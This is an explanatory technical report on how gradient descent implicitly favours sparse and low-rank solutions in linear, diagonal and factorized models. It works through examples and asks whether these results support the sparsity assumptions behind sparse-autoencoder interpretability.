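# Implicit biases of gradient descent toward sparse and low-rank solutions, and what they imply about features in large networks

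## What is implicit bias, and what would it have to show about features?

In machine learning, implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency, not caused by any term in the loss, to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones, and training reduces it. Engineers often add a term to the loss that penalises some property, such as large weights (the model's adjustable numbers, also called parameters). Such a term is an explicit regulariser. Implicit bias comes from where training starts, the rule for updating the weights, and the way the weights combine to give an output.

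Implicit bias matters for neural networks because they usually have more parameters than the training data can determine, a condition called overparameterization. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, a tiny network by current standards. The paper also showed in experiments that ordinary image classifiers could learn randomly assigned labels perfectly. Yet a classifier trained without any explicit regulariser on the true labels of ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, still put 59.8% of new pictures in the right category, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Other weights would fit the training pictures but fail on new ones, and for some reason training did not end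 at those weights.

Most research on implicit bias tries to explain that success on new data. This report is about what implicit bias implies for the network's internals. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by breaking down its internal activity, relies heavily on tools that assume the parts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any moment. Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, favours sparse solutions in some simplified models. The question is whether those proofs support the assumption behind the tools.

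### One equation in two unknowns

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the data require only that 2a + b = 2. Every point on a line satisfies this, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −4). Take half the squared error, ½(2a + b − 2)², as the loss. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. The gradient here is the error, 2a + b − 2, times the vector (2, 1). At (0, 0) the error is −2, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step leads to (0.4, 0.2). The next two lead to (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.35). Each step halves the error, and the sequence converges to (0.8, 0.4).

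The loss is the same at every point on the solution line. Gradient descent reaches that particular point because every step is a multiple of (2, 1), so a run that starts at zero can only visit points where a is twice b, and exactly one of those lies on the line. The same argument works with more data. Each update is a weighted sum of the data vectors, so parameters that start at zero stay in the span of the data, which is the set of all such sums. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that any other exact solution differs from this one by a vector at right angles to all the data, and that by Pythagoras adding such a vector makes the solution longer. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the solution of least L2 norm.

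The L2 norm is ordinary length, the root of the sum of squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values. The point (0.8, 0.4) has L2 norm 0.89 and L1 norm 1.2, while (1, 0) has 1 for both, the lowest L1 norm anywhere on the line. Minimising the L2 norm spreads weight across a and b because a small b adds almost nothing to the sum of squares. A unit of either weight adds the same amount to the L1 norm, but a unit of a moves the output twice as far, so minimising the L1 norm puts all the weight on a and leaves b at exactly zero. So plain gradient descent on a and b tends away from sparse solutions. It finds something close to (1, 0) only when the model builds a and b from products of other parameters, as the next section derives.

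The solution that training reaches also depends on where it starts. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove that for squared error on a linear model, training ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting point. A run that starts at (0, 1) ends at (0.4, 1.2). Their proof is for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, in which the parameters follow a smooth curve with velocity equal to minus the gradient. Most proofs in the field use gradient flow because a differential equation is easier to analyse than a long series of separate steps, although a computer can only run the separate steps.

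Even when the bias is known exactly, it may not explain why a model generalizes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the solution with the smallest L2 norm for classifying handwritten digits had norm 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images differently raised the norm to 390 and halved the error. A smaller norm therefore did not go with better predictions, even in a linear model where the bias is proven. Inferring interpretable features from a proven bias needs at least as much checking as inferring good predictions from it.

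### Singular values and three ways to count rank

A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and low rank is the matrix counterpart of a vector having few nonzero entries. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each taking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) describes the decomposition in these terms. The strengths are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, is their L1 norm, so minimising it favours singular values of zero, just as minimising the L1 norm of a vector favours entries of zero.

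Singular values of trained matrices are rarely exactly zero, so researchers use measures that vary continuously. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Effective rank starts from each singular value's share of the total, p, computes the entropy −Σ p log p of those shares, and takes the exponential. For a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1:

- The rank is 3.
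- The stable rank is (100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02.
- The shares are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, their entropy is 0.566, and the effective rank is about 1.76.

Stable rank and effective rank can differ widely. If the two small singular values are replaced with a hundred of the same size, the stable rank is only 2 while the effective rank is about 89. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, chose effective rank for this reason. They trained language models with an explicit penalty on the nuclear norm and then reduced the rank of the weight matrices. The models kept their quality when the number of patterns retained matched the effective rank, but got much worse when it was lower. A matrix with a stable rank near one can therefore still contain many directions that the model needs.

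Even "effective rank" can refer to different calculations. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies the formula directly to weights and gradients, but for a layer's outputs it applies the formula to their covariance matrix, which squares the singular values. In the example above, squaring first would give 1.12 instead of 1.76. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

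It also matters which matrix has the low rank. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, keep apart the weights, the gradients, the small matrices that engineers add when adapting a finished model, and the activations, which are the outputs of a layer. For the question of features the distinctions that matter are these:

- Low-rank weights mean that the matrix itself uses few directions.
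- A low-rank update means that the difference between the final and the initial weights uses few. Large networks start from random matrices of full rank, and adding a change of rank one to such a matrix leaves its rank high. Training can therefore be very economical in what it alters without producing a low-rank matrix.
- Low-rank representations mean that the activation vectors for many inputs, stacked into one matrix, lie close to a few directions. This can happen with full-rank weights if the inputs themselves vary in few directions. Conversely, a nonlinear function applied after a low-rank weight matrix can spread its outputs over many directions.

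### Four meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" is just as ambiguous. A neuron here means one hidden unit of an MLP layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Such a layer might have 1,000 neurons.

| Meaning | What there are few of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse parameters | Nonzero weights | 95% of the weights are zero, yet all 1,000 neurons respond to every input |
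| Few neurons in use | Neurons that contribute to the output on any input at all | 50 neurons do all the work and respond to every input |
| Activation sparsity | Neurons active on one given input | Each input activates about 20 neurons, with different inputs activating different ones |
| Dictionary sparsity | Dictionary directions present on one given input | All 1,000 neurons are active, but their joint activity is a sum of 10 directions out of 20,000 |

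A network with 1,000 neurons can also count as using few if they are near-copies of 50 distinct ones. Several of the proofs for nonlinear networks use this sense of "few neurons."

Sparse parameters and a small number of neurons in use are fixed properties of a trained network, while activation sparsity and dictionary sparsity depend on the inputs chosen. Activation sparsity also depends on the neuron basis, the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has no zeros. Dictionary sparsity is unaffected by rotation because the dictionary can rotate with the activations. Interpretability tools mostly search for dictionary sparsity, while the theorems mostly concern parameters or neurons in use. The report later discusses whether any of these properties implies another.

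### What sparse autoencoders assume

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) write the dictionary hypothesis precisely as x = Wf in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Here x is the activation vector on some input, and the columns of W are the dictionary, a set of directions of length one. The list f records how strongly each feature is present. Its entries are never negative, and each of them is zero on at least a fraction S of inputs. This limits the average number of features per input. For example, if there are 20,000 features and each is absent from at least 99.95% of inputs, an input contains at most ten on average. Features that fit this description are dictionary-like. Interpretability researchers usually also hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

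In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Each active feature therefore interferes slightly with the reading of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks that this interference is tolerable when features are rarely active.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to recover W and f from recorded activations. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies that list by a learned dictionary to rebuild the original vector. The list is longer than the vector because the method assumes superposition, in which there are more features than neurons. Some neurons must then respond to several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, so reading the neurons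 one at a time cannot separate all the features. The method also assumes sparsity. A dictionary of 20,000 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions offers infinitely many ways to write the same vector, and assuming that only a few directions are present narrows the choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) motivates the method with both assumptions together, treating dense activations as sparse sums over many more directions than dimensions.

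This makes a sparse autoencoder's results weak evidence of an implicit bias in the network it examines. Its training explicitly imposes sparsity, often through an L1 penalty on the list or a rule that keeps only the k largest entries, so the list will be sparse to some degree whatever the network is like. The autoencoder can also be overparameterized. Tang and colleagues proved that when the list is longer than the number of true features, many dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. In a synthetic test where they knew the true features, they found near-zero error with none of those features recovered.

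### From a theorem to a feature

Three questions stand between a proof about gradient descent and an expectation about features, and a "no" to any of them breaks the argument.

**Is the bias proved for a simple model?** It is for some models. Chou and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a diagonal linear network ends close to the solution of least L1 norm if the weights start small enough. A diagonal linear network is a linear model whose weight vector is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of two or more trained vectors. Results for nonlinear networks are weaker. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews a result about a single neuron with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. When gradient flow fits the neuron to data by squared error, no nontrivial function of the weights describes which solution it reaches. Balzano and colleagues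 describe the theory of how low rank emerges as "almost entirely limited to the setting of deep linear networks".

Chou and colleagues call it a conjecture that the implicit bias extends to realistic networks. Finding low-rank matrices or silent neurons in a trained model is not enough to test this, because other causes produce them too. One is ordinary weight decay, an explicit penalty on squared weights. Andriianov and colleagues note that applying weight decay to two matrices that the network multiplies together amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Weight decay alone may therefore explain a low-rank product in a model trained that way.

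*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists as open problems whether deep learning implicitly minimises some notion of complexity, and whether the sparse features that interpretability researchers study emerge as the solution to that minimisation. It also includes sparsity among the working assumptions of interpretability that a theory should derive or, where necessary, challenge.

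Such a theory would have to contend with the possibility that sparsity comes from the data instead. Any one sentence mentions very few of the things that language can be about, so a network that gave each of those things its own direction would have sparse codes whatever the bias of its training algorithm. Finding dictionary-like features in a language model is therefore compatible with a strong implicit bias or with none. A more informative test would compare networks with the same architecture, training data and final loss that differ in something that should matter according to the proofs, such as the size of the initial weights. Their codes should differ in sparsity if the bias shapes features, but not if the data alone are responsible.

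## Why do diagonal linear networks find sparse solutions?

A diagonal linear network is the simplest model with a proven bias toward sparsity. The size of its initial weights determines which solution gradient flow reaches. We can write the network's weight vector β, coordinate by coordinate, as u² − v², which equals the product (u + v)(u − v). Training changes β only by adjusting u and v.

The model can still represent any β, positive or negative, with a suitable choice of u and v, so the squares change only the path that training takes. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out where that path ends when every entry of u and v starts at the same positive number α, which makes β start at zero.

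### Large weights move faster than small ones

Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow on u and v gives

duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ.

Each entry changes at a rate proportional to its own size, which means exponential growth or decay. Whenever uᵢ grows by some factor, vᵢ shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays at α² throughout training. The speed of βᵢ follows from this:

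dβᵢ/dt = −4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ = −4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) · gᵢ.

Gradient flow on β itself would give just −gᵢ. The extra factor grows with the size of the weight. With α = 0.01, it is 0.0008 when βᵢ is zero and about 4 when βᵢ is one, or 5,000 times as large. A large weight therefore changes quickly in response to an error, while a weight near zero hardly moves.

If α is large, the term 4α⁴ is much larger than βᵢ², and the factor is close to 8α² for every coordinate. Training then follows the same path as plain gradient flow on β, but at a different speed, and ends near the solution with the smallest L2 norm.

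### The quantity that training minimises

Between these extremes, a change of variable gives the exact answer. Let zᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. It is roughly a straight line near zero and roughly a logarithm further out. Its derivative cancels the square root in the equation for βᵢ, leaving

dzᵢ/dt = −4gᵢ.

So z moves in plain gradient steps even though β does not. Mirror descent is the general name for algorithms that take gradient steps in a transformed copy of the parameters and then transform back.

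The previous section's argument about the span of the data now applies to z, which starts at zero and therefore stays in that span. What remains is to find a function of β whose gradient is z. It is the potential

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(x) = 2 − √(4 + x²) + x · arcsinh(x/2).

At the exact solution with the smallest Q, the gradient of Q is at right angles to every direction that leaves the fit unchanged, which means it lies in the span of the data. The endpoint of gradient flow also meets this condition. Because Q is strictly convex, only one exact solution can meet it, so gradient flow ends at the one with the smallest Q. Woodworth and colleagues had to assume that training reaches zero loss, but Chou and colleagues removed that assumption.

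The potential turns into a familiar norm at either end of the scale:

- When α is large, every βᵢ/α² is close to zero, where q(x) is about x²/4. Q is then proportional to the sum of squares, and training minimises the L2 norm. Researchers call this the kernel regime or lazy regime, because the trained parameters barely move relative to their size.
- When α is small, q(x) is about |x| ln |x|, and the largest part of Q is ln(1/α²) times the sum of absolute values. Training comes close to minimising the L1 norm. This is the rich regime.

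Woodworth and colleagues also let the entries start at different sizes. In the kernel regime, gradient descent then favors coordinates that start larger. In the limit of small α, the bias is toward a small ordinary L1 norm, regardless of the entries' relative starting sizes.

Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow in a diagonal linear network does not generally end at the exact solution whose u and v are nearest to their starting values, although it does end at the nearest solution in a plain linear model. Choosing the nearest solution gives the same two limits as gradient flow, but it approaches the L1 norm at much larger values of α.

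### The example with two weights

The data in the previous section's example require 2a + b = 2, and plain gradient descent ended at (0.8, 0.4). The only data vector is (2, 1), so in a diagonal network z must end at (2ν, ν) for some ν. Transforming back gives a = 2α² sinh(2ν) and b = 2α² sinh(ν). For small α the decaying exponentials are negligible, which leaves a ≈ α² exp(2ν) and b ≈ α² exp(ν). Hence b ≈ α√a, and since a is close to 1, b is close to α.

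For α = 0.01, the equation 2a + b = 2 gives ν ≈ 4.603, a ≈ 0.995 and b ≈ 0.010. Other values of α give:

| α | a | b | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 |

At α = 1 the network is already near the L2 solution. At α = 0.01 it is near (1, 0), but b is never exactly zero, so we can only call this solution sparse if we set a cut-off. Also, the *parameters* are what is sparse here, and only in the coordinates in which the model forms its products. A later section discusses this dependence on coordinates.

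### Why the starting values must be so small

Gradient flow needs a much smaller α to get close to the L1 solution when a and b have similar effects on the output. In the example, a unit of a moves the output twice as far as a unit of b. If the data instead require 1.1a + b = 1.1, the solution of least L1 norm is still (1, 0), but a unit of a moves the output only 1.1 times as far. With α = 0.01, gradient flow then ends at about (0.71, 0.32), and α would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ for b to fall to 0.01.

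Having many weights causes a similar difficulty. A total weight of one has the same L1 norm whether it sits on a single coordinate or is spread evenly over 1,000, but minimising the potential Q strongly favours the even spread. At α = 0.01, Q is 8.21 for the single coordinate and 1.49 for the spread. For very small α, the difference settles at ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Shrinking α further raises both values by the same amount, so the difference becomes smaller only relative to them. For it to fall to 10% of the larger value, α has to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

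Woodworth and colleagues proved a similar result. An exponentially small α is enough to bring the L1 norm within any chosen percentage of its minimum, and for some problems α must be that small. A polynomially large α is enough to bring the L2 norm equally close to its minimum. They suggest that this is one reason earlier experimenters had trouble demonstrating the rich regime in factorised matrices.

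Small starting values also slow training down. At u = v = 0, the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Such a point is called a saddle, and gradient descent takes a long time to move away when it starts nearby. The slower training can be worthwhile because the L1 solution can need far fewer examples than the L2 solution. If the true weight vector has r nonzero entries out of d and the inputs are random, the L1 solution predicts well after a number of examples proportional to r log d, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to d.

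Woodworth and colleagues also tested the effect of initial scale in nonlinear networks. They trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, multiplying its standard initial weights by various factors. Every network fitted its training data perfectly, but test error was about 1.4% for factors of up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. The standard scale was at the edge of the kernel regime. So the initial scale matters outside linear models too, but they measured test error in this experiment, not sparsity.

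### Coordinates switch on one after another

The endpoint is sparse because the weights grow exponentially at different rates. In the example with 2a + b = 2 and half the squared error as the loss, the slopes at the start are −4 for a and −2 for b. The squared entry of u that produces a starts at α² and grows like e¹⁶ᵗ. With α = 0.01, it has to grow by a factor of about 10,000 to reach one, which would take until t = 0.58 at that rate. The exponent for b grows half as fast, so b's squared entry grows only by a factor of about 100 in that time, to 0.01. By then a fits the data almost by itself, the error is close to zero, and b stops growing.

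The same reasoning covers any number of coordinates if each has a score, defined as zᵢ divided by ln(1/α²). For small α, the size of βᵢ is roughly α to the power 2(1 − |score|). A score of 0.5 gives a weight of about α, and a weight can reach ordinary size only once its score is close to 1 or −1. In the limit of infinitely small α, training then proceeds as follows:

1. While β stands still, the slopes are constant and every score changes at a constant rate.
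2. When some score reaches 1 or −1, its coordinate switches on. The weights jump to the best fit that the active coordinates can give without changing sign.
3. The new weights leave a new error, so the scores of the inactive coordinates change at new rates until another one reaches 1 or −1, or until the error is zero.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) proves that gradient flow converges to such a sequence of jumps. Between jumps, the weights stay near a saddle of the loss, which is a sparse vector that fits part of the data. A coordinate can also return to zero, for instance when a better input becomes active and makes the earlier one redundant. The sequence ends at the solution with the smallest L1 norm. There, every nonzero weight has a score of 1 or −1 that matches its sign, all scores lie between −1 and 1, and the vector of scores is a weighted sum of the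 data vectors. An exact solution has the smallest L1 norm exactly when it meets these conditions.

Training therefore stops adding coordinates once the network fits the data, which takes only a few coordinates when the target depends on a few inputs. If the target depends on many inputs, the solution won't be sparse, because the bias only favors sparse weights among those that fit the data.

With a finite α, the phases overlap. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studies how much they overlap in a model where each coordinate approaches its own target without affecting the others. It calls learning incremental if the coordinate with the larger target nearly reaches it before the other has moved much. If we require the first to reach 90% of its target before the second reaches 10% of its own, the paper's formulas imply that two coordinates with targets 2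 and 1 learn incrementally if both start below about 0.0007. With targets 1.1 and 1, they have to start below about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹. Clearly separate phases are therefore unlikely at depth two unless the targets differ a lot.

Gradient descent also jumps between saddles in linear networks with full weight matrices, where singular values take the place of coordinates. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) attributes the plateaus in these networks' loss curves to those saddles.

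### The average of the path follows the lasso

Statisticians have long used the lasso to obtain sparse solutions. It adds an explicit penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the L1 norm of the weights. When λ is large, all weights are zero, and as λ falls, the solution follows a path toward an exact fit. Berthier (2026) proved in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* that training a diagonal network can reproduce this path, with longer training corresponding to a smaller penalty. However, the average of β from the start of training up to time t matches the lasso path, rather than β at time t.

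In the example 2a + b = 2, the lasso solution is a = 1 − λ/4 and b = 0 for λ between 0 and 4. In the limit of small α, the trained a instead stays at zero until t = ln(1/α²)/16 and then jumps to one. But its *average* up to a later time t is 1 − ln(1/α²)/(16t), which is the lasso value of a for λ = ln(1/α²)/(4t).

This works because the scores accumulate the slopes over time. For squared error, the slopes are linear in β, so their sum up to time t is t times the slope at the average β. The rule that every score must stay between −1 and 1 then becomes one of the conditions that define the lasso solution.

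Berthier's theorem assumes that every coordinate of μx(μ) is monotone in μ, where μ = 1/λ and x(μ) is the lasso solution. Without this assumption, the average of a trained weight can lag behind the lasso solution. If the weight has been positive and then drops to zero, its average shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, whereas the lasso can remove a coordinate much faster.

The assumption held in 76% of 1,000 random problems that Berthier drew, each with four weights and three data points. The share could differ for problems with thousands of weights. When the assumption fails, a weaker theorem bounds how far the average's lasso objective is above the minimum. The bound depends on how strongly the path departs from being monotone. In the examples Berthier plotted, this excess stayed below 4% of the minimum, and it was about ten times smaller for the monotone problems.

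Either way, stopping early gives a sparser model with a worse fit. Training of large networks usually ends before the loss reaches its minimum, so a theorem about the endpoint alone would not apply to them even if its other assumptions held.

### Depth

A deeper diagonal network multiplies more than two trained vectors. Woodworth and colleagues analysed β = uᴰ − vᴰ for any depth D of three or more, again with equal starting values. They found the same limits, L1 for small α and L2 for large α. The L1 limit is surprising because an explicit penalty on the squared trained weights would favour sparsity more strongly as depth increased.

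Depth does make the L1 limit much easier to reach. In the model of Gissin and colleagues, a coordinate of size σ with target σ* moves at the speed

σ²⁻²ᐟᴺ(σ* − σ),

where N is the depth. At depth two the first factor is σ, which gives exponential growth. At depth three it is σ to the power 4/3. Growth is then slow for a long time and very abrupt at the end, so the leading coordinate takes off while its rivals are still within a fixed multiple of their starting values. For targets of 1.1 and 1, the largest starting value that still gives incremental learning lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ at depth three, compared with 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ at depth two.

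Greater depth also brings the final solution closer to the sparse one. When the data require 1.1a + b = 1.1 and α is 0.01, b ends at about 0.001 at depth three, compared with 0.32 at depth two. Part of this difference comes from the smaller starting product, which is 10⁻⁶ at depth three and 10⁻⁴ at depth two. If both networks started with a product of 10⁻⁴, the deeper one would still end with b at about 0.04.

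But equal starting values matter more in deep networks. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the factors start in almost any proportions, then shrank all the starting values together toward zero. They proved that training minimises a modified L1 norm, in which each coordinate has one weight for positive values and another for negative values.

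In their explanation, each coordinate has a distance to cover and a speed. The distance depends on the initial proportions of the coordinate's factors, and the speed depends on how strongly its input correlates with the remaining error. The coordinate with the shortest travel time becomes active first, and the distances become the weights in the modified norm.

At depth three, if the factors of a coordinate all start near the same positive value c, its distance is close to 1/c. In the example with 2a + b = 2, starting b's factors at more than twice the value of a's would give (0, 2) a smaller penalty than (1, 0). Both solutions are sparse, but they use different inputs. So a deep network with random initial weights predictably reaches a sparse solution, but which coordinates it uses depends partly on chance, however small the initial weights are. In the standard model at depth two, the initial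 proportions have no such influence in the limit as α goes to zero.

The loss function also changes the effect of depth. For classification with the logistic loss, Vardi reports that diagonal networks of depth k are biased toward solutions with a small 2/k quasi-norm, which is based on the sum of |βᵢ| to the power 2/k. At depth two this is the L1 norm, and greater depth gives a stronger preference for zeros. The result applies to infinitely long training. If training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, a large enough initial scale brings back the L2 bias.

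### Step size

These results all describe gradient flow, but real training takes discrete steps. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extended the theory to discrete steps for networks of any depth. They proved that gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would have ended from a slightly different starting point. The shift in starting point is at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work treated gradient descent as an approximation to gradient flow, which required exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors.

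The endpoint is then close to a minimum of a *weighted* L1 norm. The extra weight falls mostly on the coordinates that moved a lot during training, which are the ones that end up nonzero. Larger steps therefore penalise these coordinates somewhat more than the others, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut conclude that this effect does not directly promote sparsity. But if the data satisfy a standard condition for recovering sparse vectors, gradient flow and gradient descent both still end close to the true sparse vector.

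In experiments on diagonal linear networks, gradient descent had to find 100 weights, only three of them nonzero, from 20 measurements. Starting with β entries of 10⁻⁵ and using steps of 0.005, it recovered the three weights and left the others close to zero. The loss fell in drops separated by flat stretches, as the theory of jumps predicts. Training also converged with steps larger than the proof allows, so the bound on step size is stricter than necessary.

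### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from one example or a small batch, which adds noise. In a plain linear model this makes no difference to the solution. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that in a diagonal network of depth two it does. They modelled the noise as a continuous random process that fades as the loss approaches zero. For small enough steps, training then very probably ends at the minimum of the same potential Q, but with a smaller effective α:

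effective αᵢ = αᵢ · exp(−2γhᵢ ∫L dt).

Here γ is the step size, hᵢ is the mean square of input coordinate i, and the integral adds up the loss L over all of training. A smaller α means a solution closer to the L1 minimum. When the loss falls more slowly, the integral is larger and the bias is stronger. Pesme and colleagues ran a test with 40 examples, 100 weights and five nonzero true weights, and stochastic gradient descent predicted new data better than full gradient descent at every initial scale they tried.

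This seems to conflict with Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's expectation that the uneven penalty on active coordinates remains when the gradients are noisy. In Pesme and colleagues' formula, however, α shrinks by the same factor in every coordinate if all inputs have the same mean square. This is probably because a single example's gradient is its error times its input, so it is large in every coordinate while errors are large. In the full gradient, the examples' contributions to irrelevant coordinates mostly cancel. The noise therefore also lowers the effective starting size of the irrelevant coordinates, which full gradient descent leaves almost unchanged.

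## Why do products of matrices find low-rank solutions?

A diagonal linear network finds sparse weight vectors because its larger entries grow faster than its smaller ones. When a model multiplies full matrices, the singular values of the product behave in much the same way, and training tends toward matrices of low rank. But unlike a diagonal network, which has fixed coordinates, a product of matrices can also rotate the directions that its singular values belong to. Training such a product does not in general minimise the nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm that a diagonal network minimises.

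### Filling in missing entries

Researchers usually study this question through matrix completion, the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix, such as users' film ratings, from the known ones. The loss depends only on the known entries, so if we train the matrix W directly, starting from zero, the missing entries stay at zero. If we instead train two factors, with W = W₂W₁, changing one entry of a factor changes a whole row or column of W, so the known entries also influence the missing ones. When both factors are as large as W, their product can still be any matrix, so the model does not limit its rank.

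*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) studied a more general problem called matrix sensing, where each training example gives a weighted sum of an unknown matrix's entries. The researchers wrote a symmetric matrix as UUᵀ and trained U by gradient descent. From 300 such sums, with random weights, they recovered a 50 by 50 matrix of rank two, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries. This worked when U started close to zero and the steps were small. The nuclear norm of the solution was then almost the lowest possible given the data.

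They conjectured that, in general, as the starting values shrink to zero, the endpoint of gradient flow approaches the exact solution with the least nuclear norm, provided it approaches an exact solution at all.

They could prove this when the measurement matrices, which hold the weights for each sum, commute. Matrices commute if multiplying them in any order gives the same result. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches. If U starts as a small multiple of the identity, UUᵀ keeps those eigenvectors throughout training and only its eigenvalues change. The eigenvalues follow the equations of a diagonal network, so they end with the smallest L1 norm. Since they are never negative, they are also the singular values of UUᵀ, and their sum is the nuclear norm.

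The argument fails when the measurement matrices do not commute. In a diagonal network, only the total push on each coordinate matters, not the order of the pushes. With non-commuting matrices, the order changes the result, and training can drift slowly in directions that no sum of the measurement matrices can produce. Non-commuting matrices are normal in matrix completion, where the measurement matrices for two entries in the same row of a symmetric matrix never commute.

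### How fast a singular value grows

The speed of each singular value follows from the chain rule. Suppose that the product of N matrices has a singular value σ and that every factor contributes an equal share a, so σ = aᴺ. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to σ. The slope with respect to one factor's share is g · aᴺ⁻¹, so gradient flow changes that share at the speed −g · aᴺ⁻¹. A change in one share changes σ by aᴺ⁻¹ times as much, and there are N shares. Together this gives

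dσ/dt = −N · σ²⁻²ᐟᴺ · g.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that every singular value of the product obeys this equation, where g is the part of the gradient along that singular value's pair of directions. The proof assumes gradient flow from a balanced start, meaning that neighbouring factors have the same singular values and their directions line up. Factors that all start at the same multiple of the identity are exactly balanced, and small random factors are approximately balanced. The product's singular directions rotate during training and can stop only once they line up with those of the gradient.

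The speed at which a singular value σ changes scales as σ²⁻²ᐟᴺ, as in diagonal networks, so greater depth again favours larger values more strongly. To see how much this widens the gaps between singular values, suppose training pushes one twice as hard as another, with both starting at 0.001 and their directions fixed.

| Depth | Weaker singular value when the stronger reaches 1 | What happens as the stronger grows further |
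|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | The weaker grows half as fast |
| 2 | 0.032 | The weaker grows like the square root of the stronger |
| 3 | 0.006 | The weaker never exceeds 0.008 |

The weaker singular value has a ceiling at depth three because σ^(−1/3) falls at a rate proportional to the push. This quantity starts at 10 for both singular values. When it reaches zero for the stronger one, which would then be infinitely large, it has fallen only to 5 for the weaker one, whose size is then 5⁻³ = 0.008.

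Arora and colleagues also completed random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When they revealed few entries, products of three or four matrices predicted the rest much more accurately than products of two. When they revealed more entries, all of these products did well.

### Learning one direction at a time

The equation is easiest to solve when we know the whole target matrix and the loss is half the squared distance to it. If the singular directions of the product already match those of the target, the slope for a singular value with target s is σ − s. At depth two,

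dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

For a start at 0.001, the solution is

σ(t) = s / (1 + (1,000s − 1) · e⁻²ˢᵗ).

Each singular value reaches half its target s when e²ˢᵗ equals 1,000s − 1. If the target matrix has singular values 10 and 1, the first is halfway at t = ln(9,999)/20, or about 0.46, and the second at t = ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. If we stop at t = 1, the singular values are 10.00 and 0.007, so the product is almost exactly rank one. Its effective rank is 1.006, compared with 1.36 for the target. Training W directly from the same start would bring both singular values halfway at t = 0.69, so stopping early could not learn one without the other.

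Starting from a smaller value lengthens the time between the two. With a starting value of 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.001, the half-way times are 0.81 and 6.91. As in diagonal networks, the phases still overlap when the targets are as close as 1.1 and 1.

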